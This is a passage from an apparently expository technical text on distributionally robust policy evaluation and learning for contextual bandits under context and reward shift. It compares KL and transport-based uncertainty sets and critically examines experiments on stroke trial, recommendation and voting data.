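For a given α, the best η(x) is α log E₀[exp(−Y/α) | x] − α. Substituting this value gives the usual dual for each context. The new expression is a plain average over customers, so the analyst can fit α(x) and η(x) as smooth curves by maximizing it over the logged data, much as in a regression.

Fitted curves converge slowly, so Wang and colleagues correct the estimate with cross-fitting and a doubly robust formula:

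1. Split the log into at least three parts.
2. Use one part to fit the propensity model and the curves α̂(x) and η̂(x).
3. Insert these curves into the expression in square brackets. In another part of the log, calculate its value for each record whose action matches the target policy, and fit a regression that predicts this value from the context.
4. In a third part, take the regression's prediction for every record. For matching records, add the difference between the actual and predicted value, divided by the estimated propensity.
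5. Average the results, then repeat with the parts in different roles.

The estimate is approximately normal around the true worst-case value, with an error proportional to 1/√n, if two main conditions hold. The product of the propensity and regression errors must shrink faster than 1/√n, and the errors in the curves must shrink faster than n^(−1/4). The curves can converge this slowly because, as with a single α, the expression is flat at its maximum.

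For any choice of curves, the average of the bracketed expression is at most the worst-case value. If the propensities are correct, badly fitted curves therefore make the estimate too low on average, whereas the weighted estimator for joint sets tends to be too high in short logs.

The assumption that the best α is positive in nearly every context is stricter than it looks, because it requires that the lowest reward not be too common in any of them. With rewards of 0 or 1 and δ = 0.1, the success rate must be above 9.5% in every context. The worst-case value is zero in any context below that rate, even if the overall success rate is high.

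Fitting new curves for every candidate policy would be impractical, so Wang and colleagues fit one pair of curves for each action and use the pair for whichever action a policy takes. They prove that the chosen policy's worst-case regret shrinks like 1/√n, multiplied by a measure of the complexity of the policy class, and that no method can achieve a faster rate in n for every environment. Unlike the theorem for Factored DRO, theirs allows continuous contexts and infinitely many policies.

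### How large the measured advantage is

The simulation of Wang and colleagues had five context variables and three actions. Rewards were normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The logging policy took the action with the highest average reward half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, and the methods had to estimate these propensities. The comparison method was the self-normalized joint method of Si and colleagues. The average worst-case values under reward shift over 50 runs were:

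| δ | Log length | Reward-shift method | Joint method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7,500 | 0.227 | 0.055 |
| 0.05 | 19,500 | 0.231 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 7,500 | 0.158 | 0.055 |
| 0.1 | 19,500 | 0.168 | 0.062 |
| 0.2 | 7,500 | 0.078 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 | 19,500 | 0.083 | 0.022 |

The gap is large, but the comparison gives the reward-shift method some advantage because the score is the quantity that method maximizes. Si and colleagues designed the joint method to maximize the worst-case value when contexts may change as well as rewards.

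Wang and colleagues also scored the policies by their lowest average reward on 100 test datasets with randomly perturbed reward distributions. At δ = 0.1, the reward-shift method scored 0.208 and the joint method 0.188 with 7,500 records; with 19,500 records, they scored 0.217 and 0.202. The reward-shift method's advantage of 0.015 to 0.02 is much smaller than the gap of about 0.10 in the table.

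The difference in objectives may not explain all of that larger gap either. If the contexts are spread evenly over the unit ball the simulation draws them from, choosing the action with the highest average reward has a worst-case value of 0.182 under reward shift at δ = 0.1. This rule is not designed to be robust, yet it scores higher than both methods. It needs the true average rewards, which no method knows, but the joint method's score of about 0.06 is so much lower that its search may have worked poorly here. Including a non-robust method in the comparison would have helped settle this.

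Wang and colleagues also compared the two methods on data from a large randomized experiment with unemployed people in France. The policy assigned each person to intensive job counseling by either a public agency or a private one, and the reward was 1 if the person found work within six months. The reward-shift method again had the higher worst-case values over 50 runs, but these were again measured under reward shift only. The result shows that the method handles reward shift better than a method designed for a broader task, but leaves open whether more people would have found work after a real change in the labor market.

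### When the new contexts are known

If the firm has a list of prospective European customers, it does not have to guard against the worst possible age mix. The method of Kato and colleagues, which reweights each record by the ratio p1(x)/p0(x) of new to old context probabilities, also has a doubly robust version. With m contexts x′ⱼ from the new environment, it is

(1/m) Σⱼ r̂(x′ⱼ, π) + (1/n) Σᵢ [ p1(xᵢ)/p0(xᵢ) ] · wᵢ · ( rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ) )

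The formula uses the reward model to predict rewards for the new customers and the old records to correct the model's errors. It estimates the policy's actual value in the new environment, not its worst-case value, and still assumes that how rewards depend on context and action has not changed.

Wang and colleagues describe an extension that combines this correction with a worst case over rewards. Suppose the firm knows that 20% of European customers are younger but not how they will respond. With a reward radius of 0.1, the target policy's worst-case value is 0.2 × 0.378 + 0.8 × 0.113 = 0.166. Information about the new contexts can raise or lower a bound. Here the bound is lower than the 0.187 from the factored set because the known change in the age mix has a divergence of 0.19, which is outside a context radius of 0.1.

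Reweighting becomes unreliable when the new environment contains many customers who were rare in the log. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*, change the reward model instead. Their regression minimizes its loss under the least favorable reward distribution that still roughly reproduces certain averages in the log. The prediction is a weighted average of a value fitted to the log and a base value that the analyst chooses in advance. The weight of the fitted value depends on

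W(x, a) = p0(x) π0(a | x) / ( p1(x) π(a | x) )

which compares how common a combination was in the log with how common it will be under the target policy. As W approaches zero, the prediction approaches the base value. In the storage firm's original log and the European market with 20% younger customers, W is 0.25 for younger customers and 0.56 for older ones, so the prediction for younger customers relies more on the base value.

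This keeps the error bounded even if the log covers only part of the new environment. The bound that Guo and colleagues prove approaches the squared error of the base value as coverage disappears, while an ordinary regression could be wrong by any amount. The result is cautious only if the base value is low. The method also does not protect against a change in how customers respond.

Guo and colleagues tested it on nine classification datasets with many combinations of logging policy, target policy and context shift. They grouped the estimators into families by the reward model used and counted how often each family had the lowest error among 1,260 conditions:

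| Family | Probabilities known | Probabilities estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalized weighting | 40 | 60 |
| Ordinary regression | 148 | 265 |
| Robust regression without W | 93 | 84 |
| Robust regression, W for policy change only | 372 | 690 |
| Robust regression, W for policy and context change | 607 | 161 |

The two versions that use W were best in 78% of conditions with known probabilities and 68% with estimated ones. The abstract's figure of 72% is roughly the average of the two. When the probabilities were estimated, ignoring the context change in the regression worked far better than correcting for it. The ratio of old to new context probabilities is hard to estimate, and the errors destabilized the fit. These counts also overstate every family's performance, because Guo and colleagues chose each family's best estimator after seeing the results.

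Guo and colleagues also report much lower errors than the joint KL method of Si and colleagues. However, that method estimates a lower bound, and the reported error is the distance between that bound and the policy's actual value. A correct lower bound scores badly on this measure when the environment turns out better than the worst case.

### Sets that use causal knowledge

Separate radii still allow some implausible environments, because they limit only the amount of change in each part. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* proposes a set that follows the causal structure of the problem. The analyst draws a graph of which variables influence which others and writes an equation for each variable:

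variable = intercept + Σ (coefficient × direct cause) + noise

In one medical example, doctors know that LDL cholesterol raises the risk of heart attacks and strokes, but not by exactly how much. The analyst sets a lower and an upper limit on the uncertain coefficient and keeps the well-understood equations fixed. An optimizer then searches for the values within these limits that make the policy's average outcome worst. For binary variables, it approximates the logistic curve with a piecewise linear function.

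One can set the limits by fitting the same equations to different parts of the data, such as different cities, and taking the lowest and highest value of each coefficient. Statistical tests help decide which equations to treat as uncertain by checking whether each variable's distribution, given its direct causes, differs between datasets.

Suppose the storage firm found that, across American cities, 50% to 65% of younger customers bought cloud storage and 25% to 35% of older customers bought flash drives. If the age mix stayed the same, the target policy's worst-case value would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, far above the 0.245 from a reward radius of 0.1. The higher bound is valid for Europe only if the purchase rates of younger and older Europeans fall within these ranges.

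The experiments compared this method with the joint and factored KL methods on synthetic data and on the Michigan voting data, measuring the difference between each method's estimate of the worst-case value and the actual one. The actual value was the lowest result among 1,000 simulated datasets for the synthetic data, and the result in the worst of the other cities for the voting data. The causal method was the most accurate on both.

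The synthetic data suited the method particularly well because they came from linear equations whose coefficients varied within fixed ranges. The measure also favors narrow sets. A KL bound is meant to cover unobserved environments, so it should often lie below the worst result among a handful of cities. An estimate that is somewhat too low may still serve its purpose, unlike one that is too high.

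The causal method had less of an advantage in choosing policies. On the voting data, it was no better than the KL methods, and slightly worse at some sample sizes because of mistakes in the causal model. On the synthetic data, Factored DRO did not converge when choosing a policy, because the differences between the datasets required a very large context radius. Even evaluating a single policy with Factored DRO could take almost 23 hours, compared with less than an hour for the causal method and a few minutes for the joint method.

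The causal method's strongest assumption is that the analyst knows the direct causes of every uncertain variable. The analyst can account for some doubt about whether a link exists by allowing its coefficient to be zero. In experiments, the estimates varied more as a larger share of the links was rewired, because some wrong links hardly mattered while others changed the answer considerably. The method is therefore better suited to problems such as heart disease, where trials have already established much of the causal structure, than to a new market the firm knows little about.

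## Sets based on transport distance

Unlike KL sets, sets based on transport distance can include outcomes that never occurred under P0, such as a new type of customer, and they take account of how far apart outcomes are. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* shows why distance matters, using an example of patients grouped by a risk index. Two altered populations both have a KL divergence of 0.21 from the original, although the first resembles it closely and the second has far fewer high-risk patients. Their transport distances from the original, which depend on how much probability has to move and how far, are 1.42 and 2.07 respectively.

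### Moving probability instead of reweighting it

Think of a probability distribution as a heap of sand. To turn the old distribution into a new one, we move sand from some outcomes to others, and a cost function c(y, z) sets the price of moving one unit of probability from y to z. The transport distance is the price of the cheapest plan:

T(P0, P) = min over plans of E[ c(Y, Z) ]

A plan is a joint distribution of Y and Z in which Y follows P0 and Z follows P. If moving a customer from one age group to the other costs 1, a European market with 20% younger customers instead of 50% is at a distance of 0.3. If the cost is the difference in reward, and the cloud purchase rate of younger customers falls from 60% to 20%, the distance is 0.4. A manager can read these distances as percentage points, but a divergence of 0.19 is harder to interpret.

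When the cost is the ordinary distance between outcomes, T is the Wasserstein distance. When the cost is the squared distance, the square root of T is the 2-Wasserstein distance. Some authors limit this distance and others limit its square, so a radius of 0.1 in one paper can define the same set as a radius of 0.01 in another. The radius ε below always limits T.

The search over environments again reduces to one number. As with KL sets, we replace the limit with a price α per unit of transport. Each bit of probability then moves independently to wherever the sum of reward and moving cost is lowest, which gives

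V_ε(π) = max over α ≥ 0 of { E₀[ min over z of ( z + α·c(Y, z) ) ] − αε }

*Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves this formula for bounded rewards and a wide range of transport costs. The cost must be zero when nothing moves, have an upper limit, and meet a mild continuity condition. It need not be symmetric, so a hospital could assign a low cost to patients deteriorating and a high cost to patients recovering.

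### The ranking depends on the cost

Take rewards between 0 and 1 with the absolute cost |y − z|. If α is below 1, the cheapest choice is to move every reward to zero, and the minimum is αY. If α is 1 or more, nothing moves and the minimum is Y. The expression therefore peaks at α = 1, where it equals E₀[Y] − ε. (If the mean is below ε, the worst-case value is zero.)

At ε = 0.1, the worst-case expected reward is 0.40 for the coin flip, down from 0.50, and 0.35 for the sure reward, down from 0.45. In the earlier referral example, the set now includes a partner that pays a commission of only 0.35 each time, and one that pays 0.45 but defaults on 22% of referrals. Under KL divergence, the sure reward was immune and beat the coin flip by a wide margin, but here the coin flip ranks higher again.

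Absolute cost lowers every policy's value by the same amount, ε, whatever the spread of its rewards, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies until values reach zero. The bound is easy to estimate by subtracting ε from an ordinary estimate, but it doesn't help the analyst choose between policies.

Other costs do change the ranking:

| Set | Coin flip | Sure 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, δ = 0.1 | 0.280 | 0.450 |
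| Cost of 1 for any change, ε = 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.405 |
| Absolute cost, ε = 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.350 |
| Squared cost, ε = 0.01 | 0.429 | 0.350 |

When the transport cost is 1 for any change, T is the total variation distance. The worst environment then moves a tenth of the probability from the highest rewards to zero. In each of these cases, the reward falls by 1 for a coin flip but by only 0.45 for the sure reward.

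When the transport distance is squared, a few large reductions in reward count for more than many small ones with the same total. Luong and colleagues show that the worst environment lowers every reward by the same amount t, stopping at zero, where t solves E₀[min(Y, t)²] = ε. The sure reward falls by 0.1. Half of the coin flip's outcomes are already zero and cannot fall further. The other half fall by 0.141 each, so the average falls by only 0.071.

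The analyst must also decide which outcomes are possible after the shift. If the reward records whether a customer made a purchase, it can be 0 or 1 but not 0.86. Squared and absolute cost are then equal, and at ε = 0.01 the worst-case mean reward of the coin flip falls only to 0.49.

### Separate radii for contexts and rewards

In their Wasserstein paper, Shen, Xu and Zavlanos use transport distance in both layers of a factored set, with a reward radius ε_r and a context radius ε_x. Q(x, a) is again the lowest average reward within the reward radius, but the outer layer now moves customers between contexts:

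V(π) = max over α ≥ 0 of { E₀[ min over z of ( Q(z, π) + α·c(X, z) ) ] − αε_x }

Suppose the storage firm sets both radii to 0.1, with the absolute difference as the cost of changing a reward and a cost of 1 for changing age group. The inner layer lowers the target policy's purchase rates from 60% and 30% to 50% and 20%. The outer layer moves a tenth of all customers from the younger group to the older one, and the worst-case value is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. The factored KL set with both radii at 0.1 gave 0.187, but its radii limit KL divergence rather than transport cost, so the two sets do not allow the same amount of shift.

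The outer formula requires Q(z, π) for every context z that a customer could move to, including contexts absent from the log, for which there are no logged rewards. Shen and colleagues assume that every possible context has some minimum probability under P0. This assumption excludes contexts that cannot occur under P0, which the transport set was meant to cover. The set does add new reward levels, but for a new kind of customer the analyst needs a model that extrapolates from similar customers.

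Under this assumption, and with finitely many possible contexts and outcomes, the estimation error shrinks at a rate of 1/√n. The bound on this error does not grow as the radius shrinks, unlike the bound for factored KL sets.

### The cost of computing the bound

Transport sets take a lot of computation because the minimum over z requires comparing each recorded context with every possible one. One can write the whole problem as a linear program, but the stroke data that Shen and colleagues used had 9,936 distinct contexts, so a transport plan between them has almost 100 million entries.

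They therefore smooth the problem. They work with costs to the patient instead of rewards, so the worst case is a maximum, and they replace it by a soft maximum:

(1/b) · log( average over z of exp( b·g(z) ) )

Here g(z) is the patient cost in context z minus the penalty for moving there, and b controls the sharpness of the soft maximum. The soft maximum never exceeds the true maximum and is at most log(K)/b below it, where K is the number of contexts. With 9,936 contexts, b must be about 920 to guarantee an error below 0.01. The error makes the bound too optimistic, so b should not be small.

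The method uses stochastic gradient descent to avoid going through all K contexts at every step. Each step draws one context from the log and a few others uniformly from the full list, then adjusts the policy and α. The logarithm of a sample average is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true average, so the gradient is biased too. For convex problems, the total work does not depend on K and grows as the inverse cube of the desired error, so halving the error takes about eight times the work.

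### The first stroke experiment

The International Stroke Trial assigned 19,435 patients at random to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. Shen and colleagues compared patients who received both drugs with those who received neither. Their cost is the number of strokes, bleeding events and other complications within 14 days, plus 3 for a death. To create a context shift, they removed half of the patients who were not fully conscious from the training data, which left 4,340 patients. They fitted decision trees to predict the average cost.

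A policy that assigned the two treatments at random had an average cost of 0.28 in the training data and 0.38 in the test data. These are the upper bounds for that policy:

| Method | Smallest radius | Middle radius | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, observed contexts only | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Transport, smoothed, all contexts | 0.59 | 0.76 | 1.05 |
| Factored KL | 0.30 | 0.374 | 0.74 |

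The transport radii were 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1, and the KL radii were 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Shen and colleagues point out that both transport methods always gave valid upper bounds, while the KL method failed at its two smaller radii. But the transport and KL radii are not comparable, and even the lowest transport bound is 40% above the true cost. The KL bound of 0.374 is only 0.006 below the test value, and a radius somewhat above 0.1 would have given a valid and much tighter bound.

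The shape of the KL set probably did not cause that miss either. Luong and colleagues count about 23% of the trial's patients as less than fully conscious, and removing half of them produces a KL divergence of only about 0.04. A radius of 0.1 therefore covers the actual shift, so estimation error is the likely cause.

A small artificial example supports transport sets more strongly. The context is a number between 0 and 10, the cost is its square, and the true average cost in the new environment is 35.6. With each radius set to the exact distance between the two environments, the KL bound was 49.8 and the transport bound 43.4. Shen and colleagues then introduced an outlier by changing the highest recorded value from 10 to 12. The KL bound rose to 53.1 and the transport bound only to 43.7, because transport distance accounts for how far probability must move to reach the outlier and KL divergence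 does not.

### Averages inside averages

The smoothed problem contains three nested averages. The outermost is over the recorded contexts. The second, inside a logarithm, is over the contexts that each recorded context could move to. The third, inside an exponential, is the average cost in each of those possible contexts. Errors in the inner averages do not cancel, because the exponential of a noisy estimate is too high on average. Plain sampling therefore needs many inner draws for every outer one.

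Şen, Hu and Kuhn (2026), in *Multistage Conditional Compositional Optimization*, calculate that with three layers, halving the error of plain nested sampling takes 16 times as many draws if the functions are smooth and 64 times as many if they are not. Their multilevel method needs only about four times as many, the same as for an ordinary average.

The method begins with a crude estimate from few inner draws and adds corrections. Each correction is the difference between the estimate from a batch of draws and the average of the estimates from its two halves. The computer picks the batch size at random, rarely choosing a large one, and divides the correction by the probability of that size, as inverse propensity scoring divides by the probability of an action. Şen and colleagues also cap the batch size, which adds a small bias but prevents a rare batch with an enormous weight from ruining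 the estimate.

The Wasserstein paper's experiments used a simpler version with two layers, in which each combination of context and action had a fixed cost. Şen and colleagues tested the three-layer version on an artificial stroke problem with 1,440 contexts and a known solution. The best policy gave both drugs to 71% of fully conscious patients and 59% of the others. Over 20 runs of 2,000 steps, the multilevel method approached this solution faster than plain sampling with a similar number of draws, and ended closer to it. This result is empirical, because the exponentials and logarithms in the problem violate the conditions of their theorems.

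Their method assumes that one can draw new costs for any context. This is impossible with a log, so an analyst would have to draw them from a fitted model, and faster computation would not remove that model's errors.

If costs have no upper limit, the worst average cost in a 2-Wasserstein ball is the ordinary average plus the reward radius, for every context and action. The radius therefore shifts every policy's bound equally and doesn't affect which policy is best, as with absolute transport cost.

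### Caution where the log is thin

A transport set protects against a changed environment but not against having too few records. Luong and colleagues combine it with a penalty for small samples. For a context–action pair with m records, the penalty is

β(m) = M · ( √(1.571/m) + √( log(2N/γ) / (2m) ) )

where M is the largest possible reward, N the number of context–action pairs and γ the accepted probability of failure. The penalty cannot exceed M, and a pair without any records gets the full M. With probability at least 1 − γ/2, the estimated worst-case reward of every pair lies within its penalty of the true one.

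The corresponding bound in the Wasserstein paper also contains the number of possible reward values, which makes it useless for continuous rewards. Luong and colleagues remove this number by observing that the quantity averaged in the dual formula, min over z of (z + α·c(y, z)), never decreases as α increases, whatever the value of y. The sets of rewards for which it exceeds a given level are therefore nested as α varies, like the half-lines that define a cumulative distribution function. A classical inequality for such functions then controls the error at every α at once.

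Their learner, the procedure that chooses a policy from the log, works as follows:

1. Estimate the worst-case reward of each context–action pair from its records.
2. Subtract the penalty, and replace negative results by zero.
3. Use these pessimistic rewards in the outer formula, with the recorded mix of contexts.
4. Choose the policy with the highest value.

It needs no propensities, because it only averages rewards within each pair. For the storage firm's log of 1,000 customers, with an absolute-cost reward radius of 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the calculation is:

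| Customer and offer | Records | Purchase rate | Worst-case rate | After penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, cloud | 50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Younger, flash | 450 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Older, cloud | 50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Older, flash | 450 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The learner finds the best policy, which offers cloud storage to younger customers and flash drives to older ones. With a context radius of 0.1, the pessimistic value is 0.09. A valid lower bound must also allow for error in the recorded age mix, which subtracts another 0.05 and leaves 0.03. The true worst-case value is 0.32, so the bound is too loose to be of much use.

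If the policy can treat each context separately, the learner chooses the action with the highest pessimistic reward in each one. The context radius affects the choice of action only when a constraint links the contexts, such as a limited supply of a drug.

### The coverage coefficient

How much data the learner needs depends on how well the log covers the best policy. Luong and colleagues measure this by

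C = max over P of Σₓ [ P(x)/√P0(x) ] · Σₐ π*(a | x)/√π0(a | x)

The maximum runs over all context distributions in the set, and π* is the policy with the best worst-case value. C is large when the logging policy rarely took the actions that π* takes, or when the set includes distributions in which a rarely recorded context is common. For the storage firm, C rises from 2.98 without context shift to 3.28 with a context radius of 0.1, because the set then includes distributions with a larger share of younger customers, who seldom received the cloud offer.

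With probability at least 1 − γ, the worst-case regret, meaning the gap between the best worst-case value and that of the chosen policy, is at most

7.5 · M · C · √( log(4N/γ) / n )

C is finite under two conditions: the logging policy must sometimes have taken every action that π* takes, and every possible context must have positive probability under P0. The first condition is much weaker than in earlier results for factored sets, which required records of every action in every context. A hospital, for example, doesn't need data on treatments that the best policy would never use. The second condition is stricter than it would be without context shift. Because the transport distance between contexts is bounded, the set always contains an environment that gives any given context a little probability, so C is infinite if even one context is missing from P0.

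Luong and colleagues also prove that no learner can do better in general. For any learner there is a problem in which, with probability above γ, the regret is at least 0.005 · M · C · √(log(4N/γ)/n). These problems have one common context and several rare ones, with a slightly better action hidden in one rare context. Distributions in the set can shift probability from the common context to the rare ones, so missing that action leads to high regret, but the log contains little information about where it is.

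The two bounds depend on C, n and N in the same way, but their constants differ by a factor of about 1,450. For the storage firm with γ = 0.1, the upper bound guarantees a regret below 0.1 only with at least about 310,000 records. It shows which logs make learning hard, but it isn't a practical guide to how many records to collect.

Simulations support the form of the result and confirm that the constants are larger than necessary. Across 58 reward distributions and 1.16 million simulated samples, the error never exceeded the penalty β, which was always at least 2.8 times the 95th percentile of the error. In a second simulation, regret was proportional to C/√n once the log exceeded about four million records. With about a thousand records, the penalties were so large that the learner nearly always chose an action known to earn nothing. In a third simulation, Luong and colleagues made one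 inferior action up to 4,096 times rarer in the log while holding C fixed. Regret fell by 4% to 8%, whereas a bound based on the rarest pair would have grown 64-fold.

### Recommendations without a shift

The Open Bandit Dataset records which fashion items a Japanese online shop recommended and whether users clicked. Luong and colleagues used the logs of a policy that picked items uniformly at random. They estimated these click rates on test data by self-normalized weighting:

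| Policy | Men's items | Women's items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random recommendations | 0.544% | 0.483% | 0.327% |
| Joint KL | 0.614% | 0.936% | 0.837% |
| POEM | 1.570% | 1.315% | 1.086% |
| Importance-weighted classifier | 1.087% | 1.410% | 1.436% |
| Factored transport without penalty | 2.129% | 1.763% | 1.734% |
| Factored transport with penalty | 2.155% | 1.796% | 1.817% |

These results cannot show robustness to a new environment. Luong and colleagues split the rows at random into training, validation and test data, so all three come from the same environment. The context radius has no effect, because the policies treat each context separately.

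The comparison is also imprecise because the estimates for the joint KL policy rest on 16 to 34 clicks, and Luong and colleagues state that the table does not establish a significant ranking. The shop displayed three items at a time, so the random split can put items from one display into both training and test data. To get good results, Luong and colleagues also reduced the penalty to between 10% and 25% of its theoretical size, which gives up the formal guarantee.

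### The stroke trial split by country

In a second test, Luong and colleagues studied a real change of environment, again using the International Stroke Trial but now with all six combinations of aspirin and heparin doses. The reward was 1 if a patient was alive and independent after six months. Age (under 70 or not) and consciousness (full or impaired) defined four contexts. They tested on 2,002 patients from Australia, Austria, Czechia and the Netherlands, and used the other countries for training and tuning. For every policy, the probability of giving heparin, averaged equally over the four contexts, could be at most 30%. This constraint links the contexts, so the context radius can matter.

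The transport policy reached an estimated 43.36%, averaged over the four test countries with a doubly robust estimator. The same learner with both radii set to zero reached 36.30%, which is 7.06 points lower (90% interval 1.24 to 11.45). The joint KL policy reached 35.84%, and POEM and the importance-weighted classifier both reached 35.07%.

This is more relevant evidence than any result from a random split, but the results by country make it less convincing:

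| Country | Patients | Shift in contexts | With radii | Radii zero | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 594 | 0.031 | 37.57% | 32.04% | 5.53 |
| Austria | 229 | 0.072 | 43.18% | 25.25% | 17.93 |
| Czechia | 466 | 0.187 | 44.12% | 41.25% | 2.87 |
| Netherlands | 713 | 0.076 | 48.58% | 46.65% | 1.93 |

The shift is the total variation distance between the country's mix of contexts and that of the non-test countries. Austria has the fewest patients but supplies almost two thirds of the average difference, and without it the gain would be 3.4 points. Czechia, where the mix of patients changed most, shows one of the smallest gains. If protection against context shift caused the improvement, one would expect a larger gain there, although responses to treatment may also have differed between countries. The interval reflects variation between hospitals within these four countries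 and does not measure how the policy would do in a fifth. With plain inverse propensity scoring, the advantage over the zero-radius policy remains, but the intervals for the comparisons with POEM and the classifier include zero.

To tune the method, Luong and colleagues compared 36 combinations of cost and radii on 13 other countries. Most gave an estimate of 45.74%, the same as zero radii. The best combination used the largest context radius and the largest reward radius they tried, and gave 46.62%. The joint KL method gave nearly the same estimate, 46.58%.

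The reward layer used absolute cost with a radius of 0.05. Subtracting 0.05 from every pair lowers the value of all policies equally, so this radius can change the choice of policy only where it lowers a pessimistic reward to zero, the floor set because rewards cannot be negative. The floor therefore affected which policy was selected.

### Who decides what a change costs

Transport sets let the analyst choose which changes count as large or small, and the result depends on that choice. The experiments in these papers mostly use generic distance formulas. Şen and colleagues use squared distances between numerical codes for patients' characteristics. The squared distance is then 4 between fully conscious (0) and unconscious (2), and 9 between the first and last categories of a feature coded 0 to 3. If that feature's categories have no natural order, as with type of stroke, renumbering them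 would change the bound. The choice of units also affects the bound. If blood pressure is in millimeters of mercury, a difference of 10 gives a squared distance of 100, which is 25 times the squared distance between fully conscious and unconscious.

Luong and colleagues avoid this in the stroke trial by counting the share of characteristics that differ. A change of age group then counts the same as a change in consciousness. They chose this transport cost over one that is the same no matter how many characteristics differ, because it did better on the validation countries. Tuning a method this way is reasonable, but it needs outcomes from several environments, which a firm entering its first foreign market doesn't have.

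They motivate general costs by saying that the cost can express how severe a shift is, for example in its clinical consequences. This is risky advice if "severe" means harmful. A high cost keeps a change out of the set, so if a hospital assigned high costs to the most harmful changes, the bound would protect it least against them. The cost should reflect how implausible a change is, with the harm it does accounted for in the rewards.

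Judging plausibility takes knowledge of the setting. A doctor may know that hospitals differ a lot in the age of their patients but little in the mix of stroke types, and a sales manager may know which customer groups vary most between cities. Records from several past sites can test such judgments, since differences that occur often should have a low transport cost. If experts still disagree, the analyst can calculate the bound under each expert's cost function. If the preferred policy changes, as it did between the coin flip and the sure reward, the choice depends on how that disagreement is settled, and a longer log from the old environment will not settle it.

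## Choosing the size of the uncertainty set

The storage firm's log would look the same whether its next market turned out to be much like America or nothing like it. The log depends only on the old environment and the logging policy. A longer log makes the estimated worst-case value at a given δ more precise, but it cannot show which δ to use. (A radius that shrinks as the log grows, like that of Faury and colleagues, allows only for sampling error, a subject of the next section.)

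### What a radius asserts

Choosing δ = 0.1 asserts that the new environment has a divergence of at most 0.1 from the old one, and few people have an opinion about that. It is easier to judge how far the radius lets a success rate fall:

| Success rate under P0 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91.6% | 82.7% | 76.4% |
| 80% | 74.2% | 60.5% | 51.7% |
| 50% | 42.9% | 28.0% | 19.5% |
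| 20% | 14.6% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |

If a doctor thinks that a treatment with a 50% success rate might succeed only 25% of the time at another hospital, a radius of 0.1 is too small to cover that change. A radius of 0.2 also covers the loss of any 18% of customers, by the earlier rule for parts of a population.

These claims are also stronger than the bound requires. As shown earlier, the bound holds whenever the distribution of the policy's reward shifts by at most δ, even if the environment as a whole shifts by more.

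### Measuring how far past environments differed

An analyst with data from several cities or years can measure the divergences between them and assume that the next divergence will be of similar size. By the chain rule, each divergence is the sum of the divergence between the context distributions and the average divergence between the reward distributions given the context.

KL divergence is hard to estimate. It is infinite if one city has a kind of customer that the other lacks, which is almost certain when the context contains many variables. Grouping customers into broader categories removes the infinities, but it also lowers the divergence by hiding differences within each category. Sampling noise raises the estimate. If a small sample of n records and a very large one come from the same population and are sorted into K categories, their estimated divergence averages about (K − 1)/(2n)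 instead of zero.

Measuring the shift only in the policy's own reward avoids much of this. Suppose the target policy would sell to 45% of customers in one region and, because of a different age mix, to 36% in another. The age mixes have a divergence of 0.19, but the purchase rates have a divergence of only 0.017, which is the radius this policy needs. With rewards of 0 or 1, though, the analyst could skip the divergence and take the lowest of the policy's estimated values in past environments. Divergence becomes useful when the analyst wants to apply a shift measured for one policy to another.

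A firm that knows who its European customers are can measure the context shift but not the reward shift. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) offers some evidence that the context shift limits the reward shift. It compared pairs of sites within two research projects, each of which had tested the same hypotheses at many sites, and its measure of context shift was an upper bound on its measure of reward shift. These measures are not KL divergences, so the firm can't conclude that the reward divergence in Europe is below 0.19. The pattern could also fail if rewards depend on something outside the context, such as privacy law.

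Without past environments, expert judgment can guide the choice of size. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses it for a set based on transport costs. For each numerical feature, an expert states the probability ρ that it will shift by no more than u, and each unit of shift is then given a transport cost of −log(1 − ρ)/u. If a sales manager is 90% sure that customers' ages will shift by no more than five years, the cost is 0.46 per year. If the manager is only 50% sure, the cost falls to 0.14, and the set allows larger shifts in age. The formula assumes that shifts follow a Laplace distribution, because a single probability isn't enough to determine the distribution.

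All these methods assume that the next shift will be no larger than the ones people have seen or can imagine. The firm can learn little from differences between American cities about what will happen when it expands to another country.

### The Michigan voting study

Si, Blanchet and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, used a field experiment to show how one might measure δ and what follows from the choice. Before Michigan's primary election in August 2006, the political scientists Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer randomly assigned 180,002 voters, each from a different household, to one of five actions. Five in nine voters received nothing. Each of four letters went to one in nine:

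- "Civic" asked people to do their civic duty.
- "Monitored" told them that researchers would check whether they voted.
- "Self History" listed the household's past voting records and promised a follow-up letter.
- "Neighbors" added the neighbors' records and warned that the neighbors would learn who had voted.

The Neighbors letter puts the most pressure on people and raises turnout most, so a policy that maximized turnout would send it to everyone. To make the choice harder, Si and colleagues gave each action an invented cost: 0.30 for sending nothing, and 0.32, 0.34, 0.36 and 0.38 for the letters in the order above. The reward was 1 for a vote and 0 otherwise, minus the cost. The costs were close to the average turnout under each action, so every action's average reward was near zero.

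The voters lived in 101 cities. Si and colleagues held out one city at a time and used the other 100 to fit small decision trees that chose an action based on a voter's age, sex, household size and voting history. One tree maximized the ordinary estimated value, and the others maximized the worst-case value at four radii. They then estimated each tree's value in the held-out city by inverse propensity scoring.

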